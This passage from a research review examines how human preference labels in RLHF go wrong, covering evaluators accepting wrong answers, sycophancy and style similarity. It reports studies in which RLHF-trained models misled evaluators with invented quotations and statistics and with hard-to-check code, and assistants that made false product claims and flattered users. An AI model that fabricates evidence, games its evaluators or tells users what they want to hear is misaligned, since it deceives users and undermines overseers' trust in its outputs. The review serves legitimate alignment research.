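In all three settings, people approved more outputs after training, but correctness barely improved. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
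| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

On the reading task, evaluators who read arguments from the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

These are verdicts on single outputs, so it takes an assumption to turn them into preference labels. Suppose a labeller compares a right answer with a wrong one and judges each separately. If they accept only one, they choose it, and otherwise they toss a coin. With $t$ for the share of right answers they accept and $f$ for the false positive rate:

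$$P(\text{right answer preferred}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t - f}{2}$$

If $t$ is 70% (an invented figure), the right answer wins 64.5% of comparisons when the false positive rate is 41.0%. When the rate is 65.1%, the right answer wins only about 52%, and the score gap in a Bradley-Terry reward model shrinks from 0.60 to 0.10. Real labellers might do better than this, since seeing a right answer next to a wrong one can expose the mistake, but they might also simply choose the more polished argument.

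### What the trained models did differently

The original reading model often argued badly for wrong answers, and some of its arguments began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments consistently supported one option, and their faulty causal reasoning was harder to spot. Both versions made up evidence, but people found the trained model's more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked the source.

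In programming, the trained model's faulty code often passed every test the evaluators wrote. It contained fewer of the errors they looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and it was harder to follow, so they had to rely more on their own tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

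The invented statistics count as manipulative even though nobody told the models to mislead anyone. Dense code is harder to classify because it may just be badly written.

### Was it a fair test?

Wen and colleagues found that neither a few gullible evaluators nor reduced effort explained the rise in errors. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading settings and for 90% in programming. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both models in the reading settings, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

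When the team also trained models on actual correctness instead of the imperfect rewards, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. Whether RLHF produces misleading text therefore probably depends on what it rewards.

The choice of questions is a smaller worry. The team oversampled questions that both versions of a model got right or both got wrong, then reweighted the results to estimate approval and error rates for ordinary questions. The false positive rate doesn't depend on this reweighting, because it covers only questions that both versions got wrong. There were roughly 100 of those per setting, so a rise of 24 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

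Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after examining the code. During training, the reading model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, and GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from these excerpts. The reward models received none of the story, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

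Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward setting with the full story, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had shown no gain. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, and they suspect that the length limit encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

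The original team replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They argued that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts and that many companies can't afford to avoid this. They also said they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to mimic labellers with no time to check a long document. The second argument is weak because the study's own evaluators did have the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

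The critique weakens the claim about training more than the claim about people. Evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers, whatever led the model to write them. If anything, a reward model without access to the story scores arguments purely on how they sound, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of convincing text on hurried readers. But the experiment is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF would produce such text.

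### Do newer studies show the same thing?

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to confirm the pattern. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for truth. The paper tested shopping assistants built on Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. When a customer wanted a certain feature and the product data didn't show whether the cheapest item had it, the Llama 3 assistant claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When the data showed that the item lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Meanwhile, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%.

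Most of these measurements came from language models, not human labellers. One model judged what the assistants had claimed, and OpenAI's o3-mini checked the replies for misleading techniques such as paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). The paper attributes the satisfaction scores to "evaluators" but doesn't make clear whether they were people. *RLHS* (2025), the earlier paper for which the group trained these assistants, reports both simulations and human experiments. The rise in satisfaction therefore fits the idea that people reward convincing falsehoods, but it isn't a direct measurement of human labellers.

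In one study, 1,200 participants helped check o3-mini's verdicts. They read definitions of four misleading techniques, and ten people judged each reply for each technique. They hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for vague, evasive wording on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. One likely reason is that participants saw only the user's question and the reply. If an assistant praises a fund's past returns and omits its high risks, a reader who doesn't know about the risks can't tell that anything is missing.

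In a second study, Liang and colleagues showed 300 people the model's verdicts and its reasoning, and participants agreed with 89–96% of the verdicts. The team acknowledges that seeing the reasoning probably influenced participants' answers. It may have helped them notice what they had missed, or persuaded them to agree.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds of interdisciplinary tasks. As tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on fluency, structure and plausible-looking citations, and accepted well-written errors. The researchers changed both the tasks and the evaluation forms between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

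Neither Chandna and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues measured how often people accept wrong answers from a current frontier model. Better models make fewer mistakes, so labellers have fewer wrong answers to accept. If half of a model's answers are wrong and people accept 65% of those, accepted errors make up about a third of all its answers. If only 5% are wrong, they make up about 3%. But the remaining errors probably fall on questions that are hard for labellers too, so the acceptance rate could be higher there. Labels on those questions could still favour the wrong answer even if the model's average accuracy were high.

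### Which labellers catch more errors?

The best evidence that labellers differ in this respect is the gap between crowdworkers and authors in the study by Hosking and colleagues. Careful checking probably explains much of this gap, because a similar one appeared for details that misrepresented the prompt, which a careful reader can catch without specialist knowledge. Crowdworkers found such errors in 2.6% of assertive answers and the authors in 19.3%. Although the paper calls the authors "experts", they were AI researchers checking product descriptions and how-to guides. They also differed from the crowdworkers in motivation and in knowing the purpose of the study.

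Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, and they list this as a limitation. They also removed the weakest candidates before the main study, keeping 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. The readers they dropped included people who blindly agreed with the model's arguments. An unscreened pool might well do worse. Error rates didn't rise for roughly a quarter of the remaining readers, but the team didn't analyse whether these people had anything in common, and some may have been lucky.

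Time pressure could explain why labellers reward convincing wrong answers, but neither study varied the time available. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to check two texts for seven kinds of error. Few could have looked up many facts in that time. The people who produced QuALITY's answer key had no time limit, but they hadn't read the trained model's arguments, so the answer key can't show how much extra time would have helped.

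Having the passage in front of them didn't fully protect Wen's readers from convincing wrong answers. Repeating the study without the passage would show whether it helped at all. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues showed a large benefit from providing the full story, but to the models being trained, not to human evaluators.

Wen's evaluators also had a financial reason to be accurate. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, but still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. The study had no comparison group on flat pay, so the effect of the bonus is unknown.

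The programmers' bonus may have encouraged guessing. A fully confident verdict paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75% confidence paid $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" paid $2. A programmer with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect an average of $5 from a fully confident guess, but only $2 from answering "unsure". The team wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, which they counted as not approving the program. The same bonus applied to both models' programs, so it doesn't readily explain why the false positive rate rose after training. But it may have made the rate higher for both models than it would have been if labellers could answer "unsure" without losing money.

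## Do labellers prefer text that shares their own views?

Nearly all labellers miss certain errors, but a labeller's own opinions may determine which other errors they miss. Suppose a parent tells a chat assistant, "Sugar makes my son hyperactive, so I'm banning cake at his party. Any tips?" Answer A gives tips for a sugar-free party. Answer B says that sugar probably isn't the cause and that parties are exciting with or without cake. A labeller may pick A because it agrees with the parent, which rewards sycophancy if the parent is wrong. A labeller who also believes that sugar makes children hyperactive may instead pick A because it matches their own view.

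Labellers might choose A because they believe the claim about sugar themselves, or because they think an assistant should agree with the person asking. The label is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Teaching labellers that the claim is a myth would remove the first reason, but they might still choose A for the second.

### Whose view does the answer match?

A small change to the earlier multilevel model separates the two effects. Take pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't, and let $P$ be the probability that a labeller picks the agreeing one:

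$$\ln\frac{P}{1 - P} = q + a + b\,s$$

Here $q$ is the agreeing answer's advantage in everything other than agreement, such as accuracy or clarity, and $a$ is the bonus it gets for agreeing with the user. As before, $b$ is the strength of self-agreement. The value of $s$ is +1 if the labeller shares the user's view and −1 if they hold the opposite view.

If every labeller shares the user's view, $s$ is always +1 and researchers can estimate only the sum $q + a + b$. They can estimate $b$ separately only if some labellers disagree with the user and the data record which ones.

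### The agreement bonus in existing labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how well agreement with the user predicts existing human preference labels. They sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. Two of the features concerned how well a response agreed with the beliefs, biases and preferences that the user had stated or implied.

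Each feature counted as +1 or −1 depending on which response had more of it, or 0 if both had similar amounts. A logistic regression then predicted the labeller's choice from a weighted sum of these values. This amounts to a Bradley-Terry model in which each feature's contribution to the score gap is visible. It predicted 71.3% of new labels correctly, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset (roughly 72%).

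Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, even when the team left out part of the data or removed other features, though assertiveness was stronger in some of these checks. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so labellers choosing between two otherwise similar responses would split at most about 56 to 44. A 56 to 44 split corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, the same gap that a pool of 70 supporters and 30 opponents would produce in the car-ban example. Labellers also favoured truthful responses, all else being equal.

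Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different measure. They had a language model rate how agreeable each response was, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. In HH-RLHF, labellers preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The two responses were equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding those ties, labellers preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% in Chatbot Arena, but only 52% in Community Alignment, whose labellers came from five countries.

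These raw figures don't control for other qualities, and often the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, the preferred response was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, where agreement is more concerning, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

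Both studies relate an answer's content to its label, but neither measures whether labellers prefer answers that share their own views, because both compare the answer with the user's view and don't record the labeller's. HH-RLHF is especially unhelpful here because its labellers judged from the user's position. They may have favoured answers that agreed with the user because they held the same belief, or because they assumed a user would want agreement.

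A reward model can favour agreement with users even when no human labelled its training data. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, Google's open-weight language model, which was given Anthropic's constitution for Claude as a guide. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the paper reports that sycophancy still had a positive weight in the fitted reward. A positive weight on agreement is therefore poor evidence that the labellers shared users' beliefs.

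### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests two reasons why labellers might favour an answer that agrees with a false belief. They may find it more supportive, even if they don't hold the belief themselves, or they may hold the belief too. If shared belief contributes much, the bias should be strongest when people label answers to their own prompts (author-coupled labelling), because they usually hold the beliefs they put into those prompts. The paper therefore conjectures that author-coupled labelling leads to more sycophantic reward models and assistants than labelling by independent people. Its theorems concern how training affects a model when the labels already contain such a bias.

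The size of this effect depends on how common the belief is. As a hypothetical example, suppose the two answers are otherwise equally good ($q = 0$), the bonus for agreeing with the user is 0.2 and the strength of self-agreement is 0.4. A labeller who shares the user's belief then picks the agreeing answer 65% of the time, and one who rejects it picks that answer 45% of the time.

| Who labels | Labellers who share the user's belief | Comparisons won by the agreeing answer | Score gap in its favour |
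|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 100% | 65% | 0.60 |
| Independent people | 50% | 55% | 0.19 |
| Independent people | 10% | 47% | −0.12 |

With independent labellers, the agreeing answer loses its advantage when the misconception is rare, but keeps part of it when half the pool shares the misconception. If self-agreement were zero, the agreeing answer would win 55% of comparisons in every row, regardless of who labelled.

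Independent labelling could also do harm. If the user is a specialist with a correct but surprising belief, most independent labellers may reject the belief and mark down an answer that agrees with it.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture, and apparently no one else has published a test of it. They used existing reward models to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them, without varying who had labelled the training data. Even if author-coupled labels proved more biased, self-agreement might not be the reason, because people may dislike being contradicted about something they have just written, whether or not they feel strongly about it.

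Comparing Chatbot Arena with Community Alignment doesn't isolate the effect of judging answers to one's own questions, as Arena voters usually do, because the datasets also differ in the models that wrote the answers, the topics and the instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an Arena voter may pick the answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment labeller may think more explicitly about values. They didn't compare coupled and independent labelling within one dataset.

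### Independent labellers and common misconceptions

In a second experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the labellers had not written the prompts, but they could still favour replies that matched their own views. The team collected 266 misconceptions, such as "eating carrots improves night vision" and "diamonds are formed from coal", and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers then compared a reply that convincingly agreed with the user and a reply that corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong. Five people judged each pair, without internet access.

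Labellers tended to prefer the correction to the sycophantic reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The team defined difficulty by the probability that the language model Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true. Misconceptions that a language model rates as likely to be true are probably common among people too, so more of the labellers may have believed the harder ones, which would be self-agreement. But the hardest group also includes "the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational", on which many people have no opinion. A labeller with no opinion might have found the sycophantic reply more convincing. The team could have distinguished these explanations by asking labellers beforehand whether they believed each misconception.

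The replies also differed in quality. For each misconception, the team generated 4,096 sycophantic replies and used a reward model to pick the best, but didn't describe a similar search for the best correction. This suits an experiment meant to test how people would cope with a highly capable sycophant, but it makes the result weaker evidence that people prefer replies that agree with them.

In the team's tests, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually favoured corrections that came with an explanation, but still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. An experimenter could therefore make the preference for agreement look large or small by changing the quality of the corrections.

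### Prior beliefs and the strength of an argument

Psychologists use the term biased assimilation for the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and find fault with evidence that doesn't. The classic paper is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024) cites it, along with later work, as showing that readers' prior beliefs can influence how they interpret an argument and how persuasive they find it. This literature gives good reason to expect that labellers will prefer text that shares their views, but it long predates language models and doesn't establish how large the effect would be when labellers compare two fluent chatbot answers.

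Votes on online debates come closer to preference labels. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) describes 78,000 debates from debate.org, in which two people argue opposite sides and the audience votes. Voters can fill in a profile with their political and religious ideology and their stance on issues such as abortion. Durmus and Cardie originally used these debates in 2018 to study how voters' prior beliefs, and their similarity to the speakers, affected who won.

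Each vote in this dataset compares two texts and is linked to an identifiable person who has stated their views. Few preference datasets include this much information about their labellers. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights can also vote on the same debate, which the multilevel model requires.

Such data can still mislead. Voters choose which debates to read, so the opponents who read a debate about abortion may be unusually committed. A voter who shares a debater's stance may also share their religion or manner of arguing. A voter could also fill in their profile after a debate had changed their mind.

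*Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) first recorded participants' personality traits and prior beliefs about political issues. Participants then read factual or emotional exchanges from an online forum, or edited, balanced arguments, and the researchers tried to predict how much each person's beliefs would change.

Belief change and preference are different outcomes, though. Someone who already favours a car ban may choose an essay for it over one against it without changing their view at all. Labels could therefore strongly favour texts that match the labellers' own views even when those texts have persuaded nobody.

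### What happened in 37 of 42 posts?

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, recorded both whether labellers agreed with an argument and whether they chose it. For each of 100 posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, they paired a human reply that had changed the poster's mind with a counterargument written by GPT-3.5. Three crowdworkers living in the US judged each pair. They said whether they agreed with the post and with each reply, then chose the reply "more likely to change the opinion holder's view". By majority vote, they chose GPT-3.5's reply for 83 of the 100 posts.

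In 42 cases, the labellers agreed with only one of the two replies, and in 37 of those they also chose that reply. Dönmez and Falenska cautiously describe this as a potential preference bias. The full breakdown is as follows:

| Labellers agreed with | Posts | Chose the human reply | Chose GPT-3.5's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both replies or neither | 58 | 9 | 49 |
| Only the human reply | 9 | 6 | 3 |
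| Only GPT-3.5's reply | 33 | 2 | 31 |

In the 42 posts where labellers agreed with only one reply, they chose that reply 37 times. This overstates the link between agreement and choice, because labellers chose GPT-3.5's reply 84% of the time even when they agreed with both replies or neither. At that rate, about 29 of the 42 choices would have matched the labellers' agreement by coincidence. The nine posts where labellers agreed only with the human reply are better evidence. Labellers chose the human reply in six of them, compared with 16% of the time when they agreed with both or neither. If each post counts as independent, a difference in choices this large between these nine posts and the 33 where labellers agreed only with GPT-3.5's reply would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Agreement and choice therefore do seem to go together, but the estimate of how strongly rests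 on very few posts.

This is still not evidence that labellers favour their own side. Both replies argue against the same post, so a labeller's prior opinion of the post gives them little reason to agree with one reply and not the other. They more likely agreed with a reply because of its reasons or tone. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's replies expressed trust in the poster, often with phrases such as "I understand your perspective".

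The labellers also reported their agreement after reading the replies, so the replies may already have persuaded them. And because they were predicting what would persuade the poster, a labeller could find a reply unconvincing and still correctly predict that it would work. The human replies had persuaded the posters, but nobody tested GPT-3.5's replies on the posters.

### Opposing views can look more extreme

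Labellers' beliefs might also affect their labels by changing how they interpret a text. In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) asked 398 crowdworkers whether each of 2,050 statements from US news articles agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral on the claim that global warming is a serious concern. Eight people judged each statement, and each person judged 30 to 50 statements, so they could estimate differences between labellers separately from differences between statements.

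The researchers expected sceptics to see statements as exaggerating the threat, and the results were consistent with this. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other labellers to say that a typical statement treated warming as serious. Democrats were slightly less likely to say so, though this difference was less clear once the model included other characteristics.

A factor of 1.05 is small. In the final labels, 38% of statements fall in the "serious concern" category, so this factor would raise that share by about two points among Republicans. According to *Voices in a Crowd* (2024), only 21% of the labellers were Republicans, so their tendency would change the pooled share by less than half a point. The tendency probably matters most for ambiguous statements such as "The global warming debate is over", which received all three labels.

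This is an effect on perception, since the labellers weren't choosing the text they liked. It could affect their preferences if a developer asks them to reward balance. A labeller who sees an answer they disagree with as more extreme than it is would then rate it lower in good faith.

Experiments with charts suggest that people perceive bias in text they disagree with. Stokes, Bearfield and Hearst (2024), in *The Role of Text in Visualizations*, showed people ambiguous charts of a contest between a Blue side and a Green side. In some versions, a title or note favoured one side, for instance by saying Blue had received more votes year after year. Participants predicted the winner and judged whether the chart's author was biased. The first of the two studies had 640 participants.

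In both studies, people whose prediction went against the text saw the author as more biased. The text had little effect on predictions overall, so most of these people would probably have disagreed with it anyway. The analysis was exploratory, and a chart about two invented teams is very different from a chatbot's answer about taxes. But participants had no long-standing loyalty to either team. If a guess made moments earlier can affect judgements of bias, political convictions plausibly could too.

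Chatbot users may mistake agreement with their own views for a lack of bias. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Asking labellers which answer is less biased may therefore partly measure which answer agrees with them.

### Could the preference be reasonable?

Labellers who clearly prefer answers that match their views may be biased, but they may also hold those views only because the answers have just persuaded them.

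A careful reader may also have good reason to distrust an argument because of its conclusion. Suppose a labeller thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being true, then reads an argument for it and can't find a flaw. Let's say that people can produce an argument with no visible flaw for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The argument is then four times as likely to exist if the claim is true, which multiplies the odds by four:

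$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.80}{0.20} = \frac{4}{19}$$

The labeller should now think the claim has a 17% chance of being true, even though the argument seems sound. Another labeller who starts at 50% should end at 80%. Both read the same text and reasoned in the same way, but they will reasonably rate the argument very differently.

This kind of doubt can make labellers harder to manipulate. A labeller who knows that vaccines don't cause autism is right to suspect a slick argument that they do. But if the 5% comes from a misconception, the same reasoning will lead the labeller to reject good corrections. Labellers can also count their original belief twice, by judging an argument weak because its claim seems unlikely and then treating that weakness as new evidence against the claim.

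Labellers might also prefer text that shares their views because it is better argued. Arguments for a true conclusion can use real evidence, so they may well be better on average than arguments for a false one, and well-informed labellers would tend to notice the difference.

### An experiment that could separate these explanations

Researchers could settle much of this question by recording labellers' beliefs, varying the user's view at random and having everyone judge the same answers. At least a week before the labelling, they would ask labellers about perhaps 40 topics, mixing in unrelated questions so that the purpose isn't obvious. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) took judges' prior beliefs into account in a similar way when it examined how people judged claims about COVID-19.

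For each topic, writers would produce one answer on each side, matched in length, tone and amount of evidence. The user's prompt would state one of the two views, chosen at random. If the "yes" answer were better written, it would agree with the prompt for half of the labellers and disagree with it for the rest, so its advantage would cancel out when researchers estimated how much labellers favour agreement.

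Suppose labellers who share the user's view choose the answer that agrees with the user 62% of the time, and labellers who hold the opposite view choose it 50% of the time. The log-odds are 0.49 and 0. Half their sum is the bonus for agreeing with the user, and half their difference is the strength of self-agreement, so each effect is about 0.24.

Reliably detecting a 12-point difference would take around 265 labels in each group. Detecting a six-point difference, between 56% and 50%, would take nearly 1,100 in each. Both figures assume independent labels, so researchers would need more labels if each person labelled many pairs.

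Even if the user's view were randomly assigned, labellers who hold different beliefs may also know different things. Researchers could add questions with checkable answers and plant the same kind of error, such as a wrong sum, in answers on both sides. If labellers accepted the wrong sum more often when they liked the conclusion, they would be making a mistake whatever their beliefs. Researchers could also use invented topics, such as a planned bridge in a fictional town, and give each labeller one of two short background reports at random. They would then have created the difference in beliefs themselves and would know what evidence each labeller had seen.

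To test the author-coupling conjecture, researchers could ask some participants to write their own prompts and label the answers, then give the same prompts and answers to strangers whose beliefs they had already recorded. If strangers who share the prompt writer's view choose the answer that agrees with it more often than strangers who reject that view, the labels show self-agreement. If prompt writers choose that answer more often than strangers who share their view, writing the prompt also affects the choice.

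## Do labellers prefer text that sounds like them?

Two labellers who agree about everything may still write differently. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to stop a tap dripping and gets two answers, both recommending a new washer. Answer A begins, "Turn the water off first, or you'll soak the kitchen." Answer B begins, "Before commencing the repair, isolate the water supply." If people who write formally choose B more often than people who write casually, the labels may reflect style similarity, meaning how closely a text's wording, dialect or tone resembles the labeller's own. If both groups choose B equally often, the labels reflect a taste the groups share.

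The two effects can easily occur together. Suppose formal writers choose B 70% of the time and casual writers choose it 60% of the time. B's general advantage is then 0.63 and the effect of similarity is 0.22, by the same arithmetic as for self-agreement. B wins 65% of comparisons if the two groups are the same size, and 68% if there are four formal writers for every casual one. Changing the mix of labellers makes little difference here because even casual writers mostly prefer the formal answer.

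### Predicting labels without reading the answers

General preferences can predict labels about as well as a model that reads the answers. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watch a video clip and pick the more accurate of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in it. They fitted a simple regression that used only the length of each description and which of seven models had written it. On 1,625 comparisons, the regression scored 65.8 on a measure similar to accuracy, where 100 is perfect. A seven-billion-parameter model trained to judge the descriptions' text scored 66.5, and the best judges that also took the video as input scored about 67.

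Length contributed little to the regression, which scored 56.1 with length alone and 65.5 with the writing model's identity alone. The writing models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Each model had a recognisable style, and a basic text classifier could identify the model 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

A trained judge could therefore do well by recognising the style and picking the usual winner. The judges seem to have done roughly this, since they still picked the usual winner 63–80% of the time when the human labeller had gone against it.

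The win rates needn't come from style, though. A model that wins 79% of its comparisons may describe emotions better. Yang and colleagues also trained a reward model whose content score couldn't correlate with length or with the usual win rate of the model that wrote the text, and that score predicted the labels no better than chance. They acknowledge that removing these correlations may have removed real quality along with style, and they warn against concluding that human preferences are inherently about style.

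The audit doesn't show whether similarity affected the labels, because it has no information about the labellers and only one label per comparison. If most of the labellers happened to write like the winning model, a preference for writing like their own would look the same as a general preference for the model's style.

### Why similarity might matter

Similarity-attraction is the tendency to like people who resemble oneself. *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, reviews research that extends the idea to language. In one study, waitresses got bigger tips when they repeated customers' orders word for word instead of paraphrasing them. In another, people preferred computers whose voices matched their own level of extroversion. According to communication accommodation theory, speakers adapt to each other because they want approval or want to be understood, and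 listeners usually respond well.

A common measure is linguistic style matching, which compares how often two people use function words such as "the", "of" and "but". If a category of words makes up a share $p_1$ of one person's text and $p_2$ of the other's, the usual score for that category is:

$$\text{LSM} = 1 - \frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{p_1 + p_2}$$

If articles make up 8% of a labeller's words and 6% of an answer's, the score for articles is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. Researchers average the scores over several categories of function words, typically nine. Function words depend much less on the topic than nouns do, so an essay for a car ban and an essay against it could both match a labeller's style closely.

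The evidence that matching language styles makes people like each other is mixed. McMahon reports that Niederhoffer and Pennebaker found no significant link between style matching and how highly people rated a conversation, across three experiments. A study of couples found that closer matching went with more positive emotion when they discussed one partner's personal worries, but less when they discussed a problem in the relationship. Matching might intensify the existing mood.

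Most of this research studies people in conversation, whereas a labeller reads a finished answer, often to somebody else's question. Research on presidential debates is closer to the labeller's situation, and it found that viewers gave better ratings to candidates who matched their opponents' style. Similarly, a labeller might like an answer because it matches the user's style, even if the labeller writes nothing like the user. With author-coupled labelling, researchers can't separate similarity to the user from similarity to the labeller.

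There is more research on matched messages, but it is less relevant than it sounds. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022) combined 702 experimental tests of motivational matching, which means fitting a message to its readers' goals, values or identities. A gym advert might promise better health to one reader and new friends to another. Those adverts give different reasons to join, so even a large benefit from matching wouldn't show that people favour the same reasons in a familiar style. The average effect of matching therefore can't be used to estimate how style affects preference labels.

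### Direct tests with chatbots

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) comes closest to measuring style similarity and preference together. People talked to a dialogue system, then rated how much they liked the conversation and how similar the system's style was to their own. The two ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.75 in one type of conversation and 0.67 in the other.

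The same person gave both ratings, so either could have influenced the other. Somebody who enjoyed the chat may have decided afterwards that the system talked like them, much as crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues let a general impression affect their specific judgements. The dataset also includes third-party ratings of style similarity, which the user's enjoyment is less likely to affect. A measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as function-word matching, would be safer still.

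In a small experiment by McMahon, twenty people each had six short debates with a chatbot that argued against their view on questions such as whether 21 should be the legal driving age. McMahon told the chatbot to match the participant's style in half the debates and to avoid it in the other half. When matching, the chatbot reused about twice as many of the participant's words.

Participants moved an average of 5.7 points on a 100-point scale towards the matching chatbot's position and 7.2 points towards the mismatched one's. They trusted the matching chatbot slightly more, at 3.1 out of 5 compared with 2.8. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 20 participants only a large difference would have been.

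The two chatbots also differed in more than their similarity to the participant. To keep the mismatched chatbot consistent, McMahon let it sound like an analyst or a policy adviser, which may have made it seem more expert. The matching chatbot had to repeat the participant's vocabulary, which left it less room for new arguments.

Participants found the matching chatbot's arguments easier to understand (4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.2) and the conversations less demanding. These were the only two significant differences among ten additional questions, so they need replication. If they hold up, labellers might choose text that sounds like them because it is easier to follow. The benefit to those labellers would be real, but a reward model trained on their choices would favour the same style for users who write differently and may find it harder to follow.

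A fairer test would use pairs of labellers who write differently. A language model would rewrite the same answer in each labeller's style, and both labellers would compare the two versions. Each version would match one labeller and not the other, so any advantage in clarity or polish would cancel out. Researchers would need to check that the rewriting hadn't changed the meaning.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) also used rewriting, to study language models as judges, which tend to favour their own outputs. When another model rewrote all the answers in the same style, this self-preference shrank but didn't disappear. Style seems to explain part of it, and the content of the answers may explain some of the rest. Developers who use models as labellers have to deal with this bias, though the study doesn't show that people share it.

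### When less similar replies persuade more

One large analysis of online arguments seems to contradict the idea that similarity helps persuade people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) studied 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Replies less similar to the original post were more likely to have succeeded, with an odds ratio of 1.15, which turns an even chance into about 53%. The analysis controlled for eight other features, including reply length and whether the reply contained links.

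However, Chen and colleagues measured similarity in content. They counted the distinct words that a post and a reply shared, as a proportion of all the distinct words in either. If the two texts use 100 different words between them and share 20, their similarity is 0.2 and their dissimilarity is 0.8. The team first removed stopwords, the very common words that include most function words, and so left out much of what linguistic style matching measures. A reply could match the poster's style perfectly and still count as highly dissimilar because it raised new points.

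New points probably help because the posters had already explained their reasoning, so a reply that repeated it gave them little reason to reconsider. This might also explain why McMahon's matching chatbot wasn't more persuasive, since it was instructed to repeat participants' topic words. Researchers who use shared vocabulary to measure similar style could therefore miss a real preference for familiar style, because repeated content offsets its effect.

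Eight language models had the opposite tendency when asked to predict whether each reply would change the poster's mind. They were more likely to predict a change if the reply's vocabulary was close to the post's (an odds ratio of 0.91 for dissimilarity). A developer who used models to label persuasive text might therefore reward repetition of the post's wording that people don't find convincing. But the models were predicting a change of mind, and their labels might differ if they were asked which reply was better.

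### Dialect and reward models

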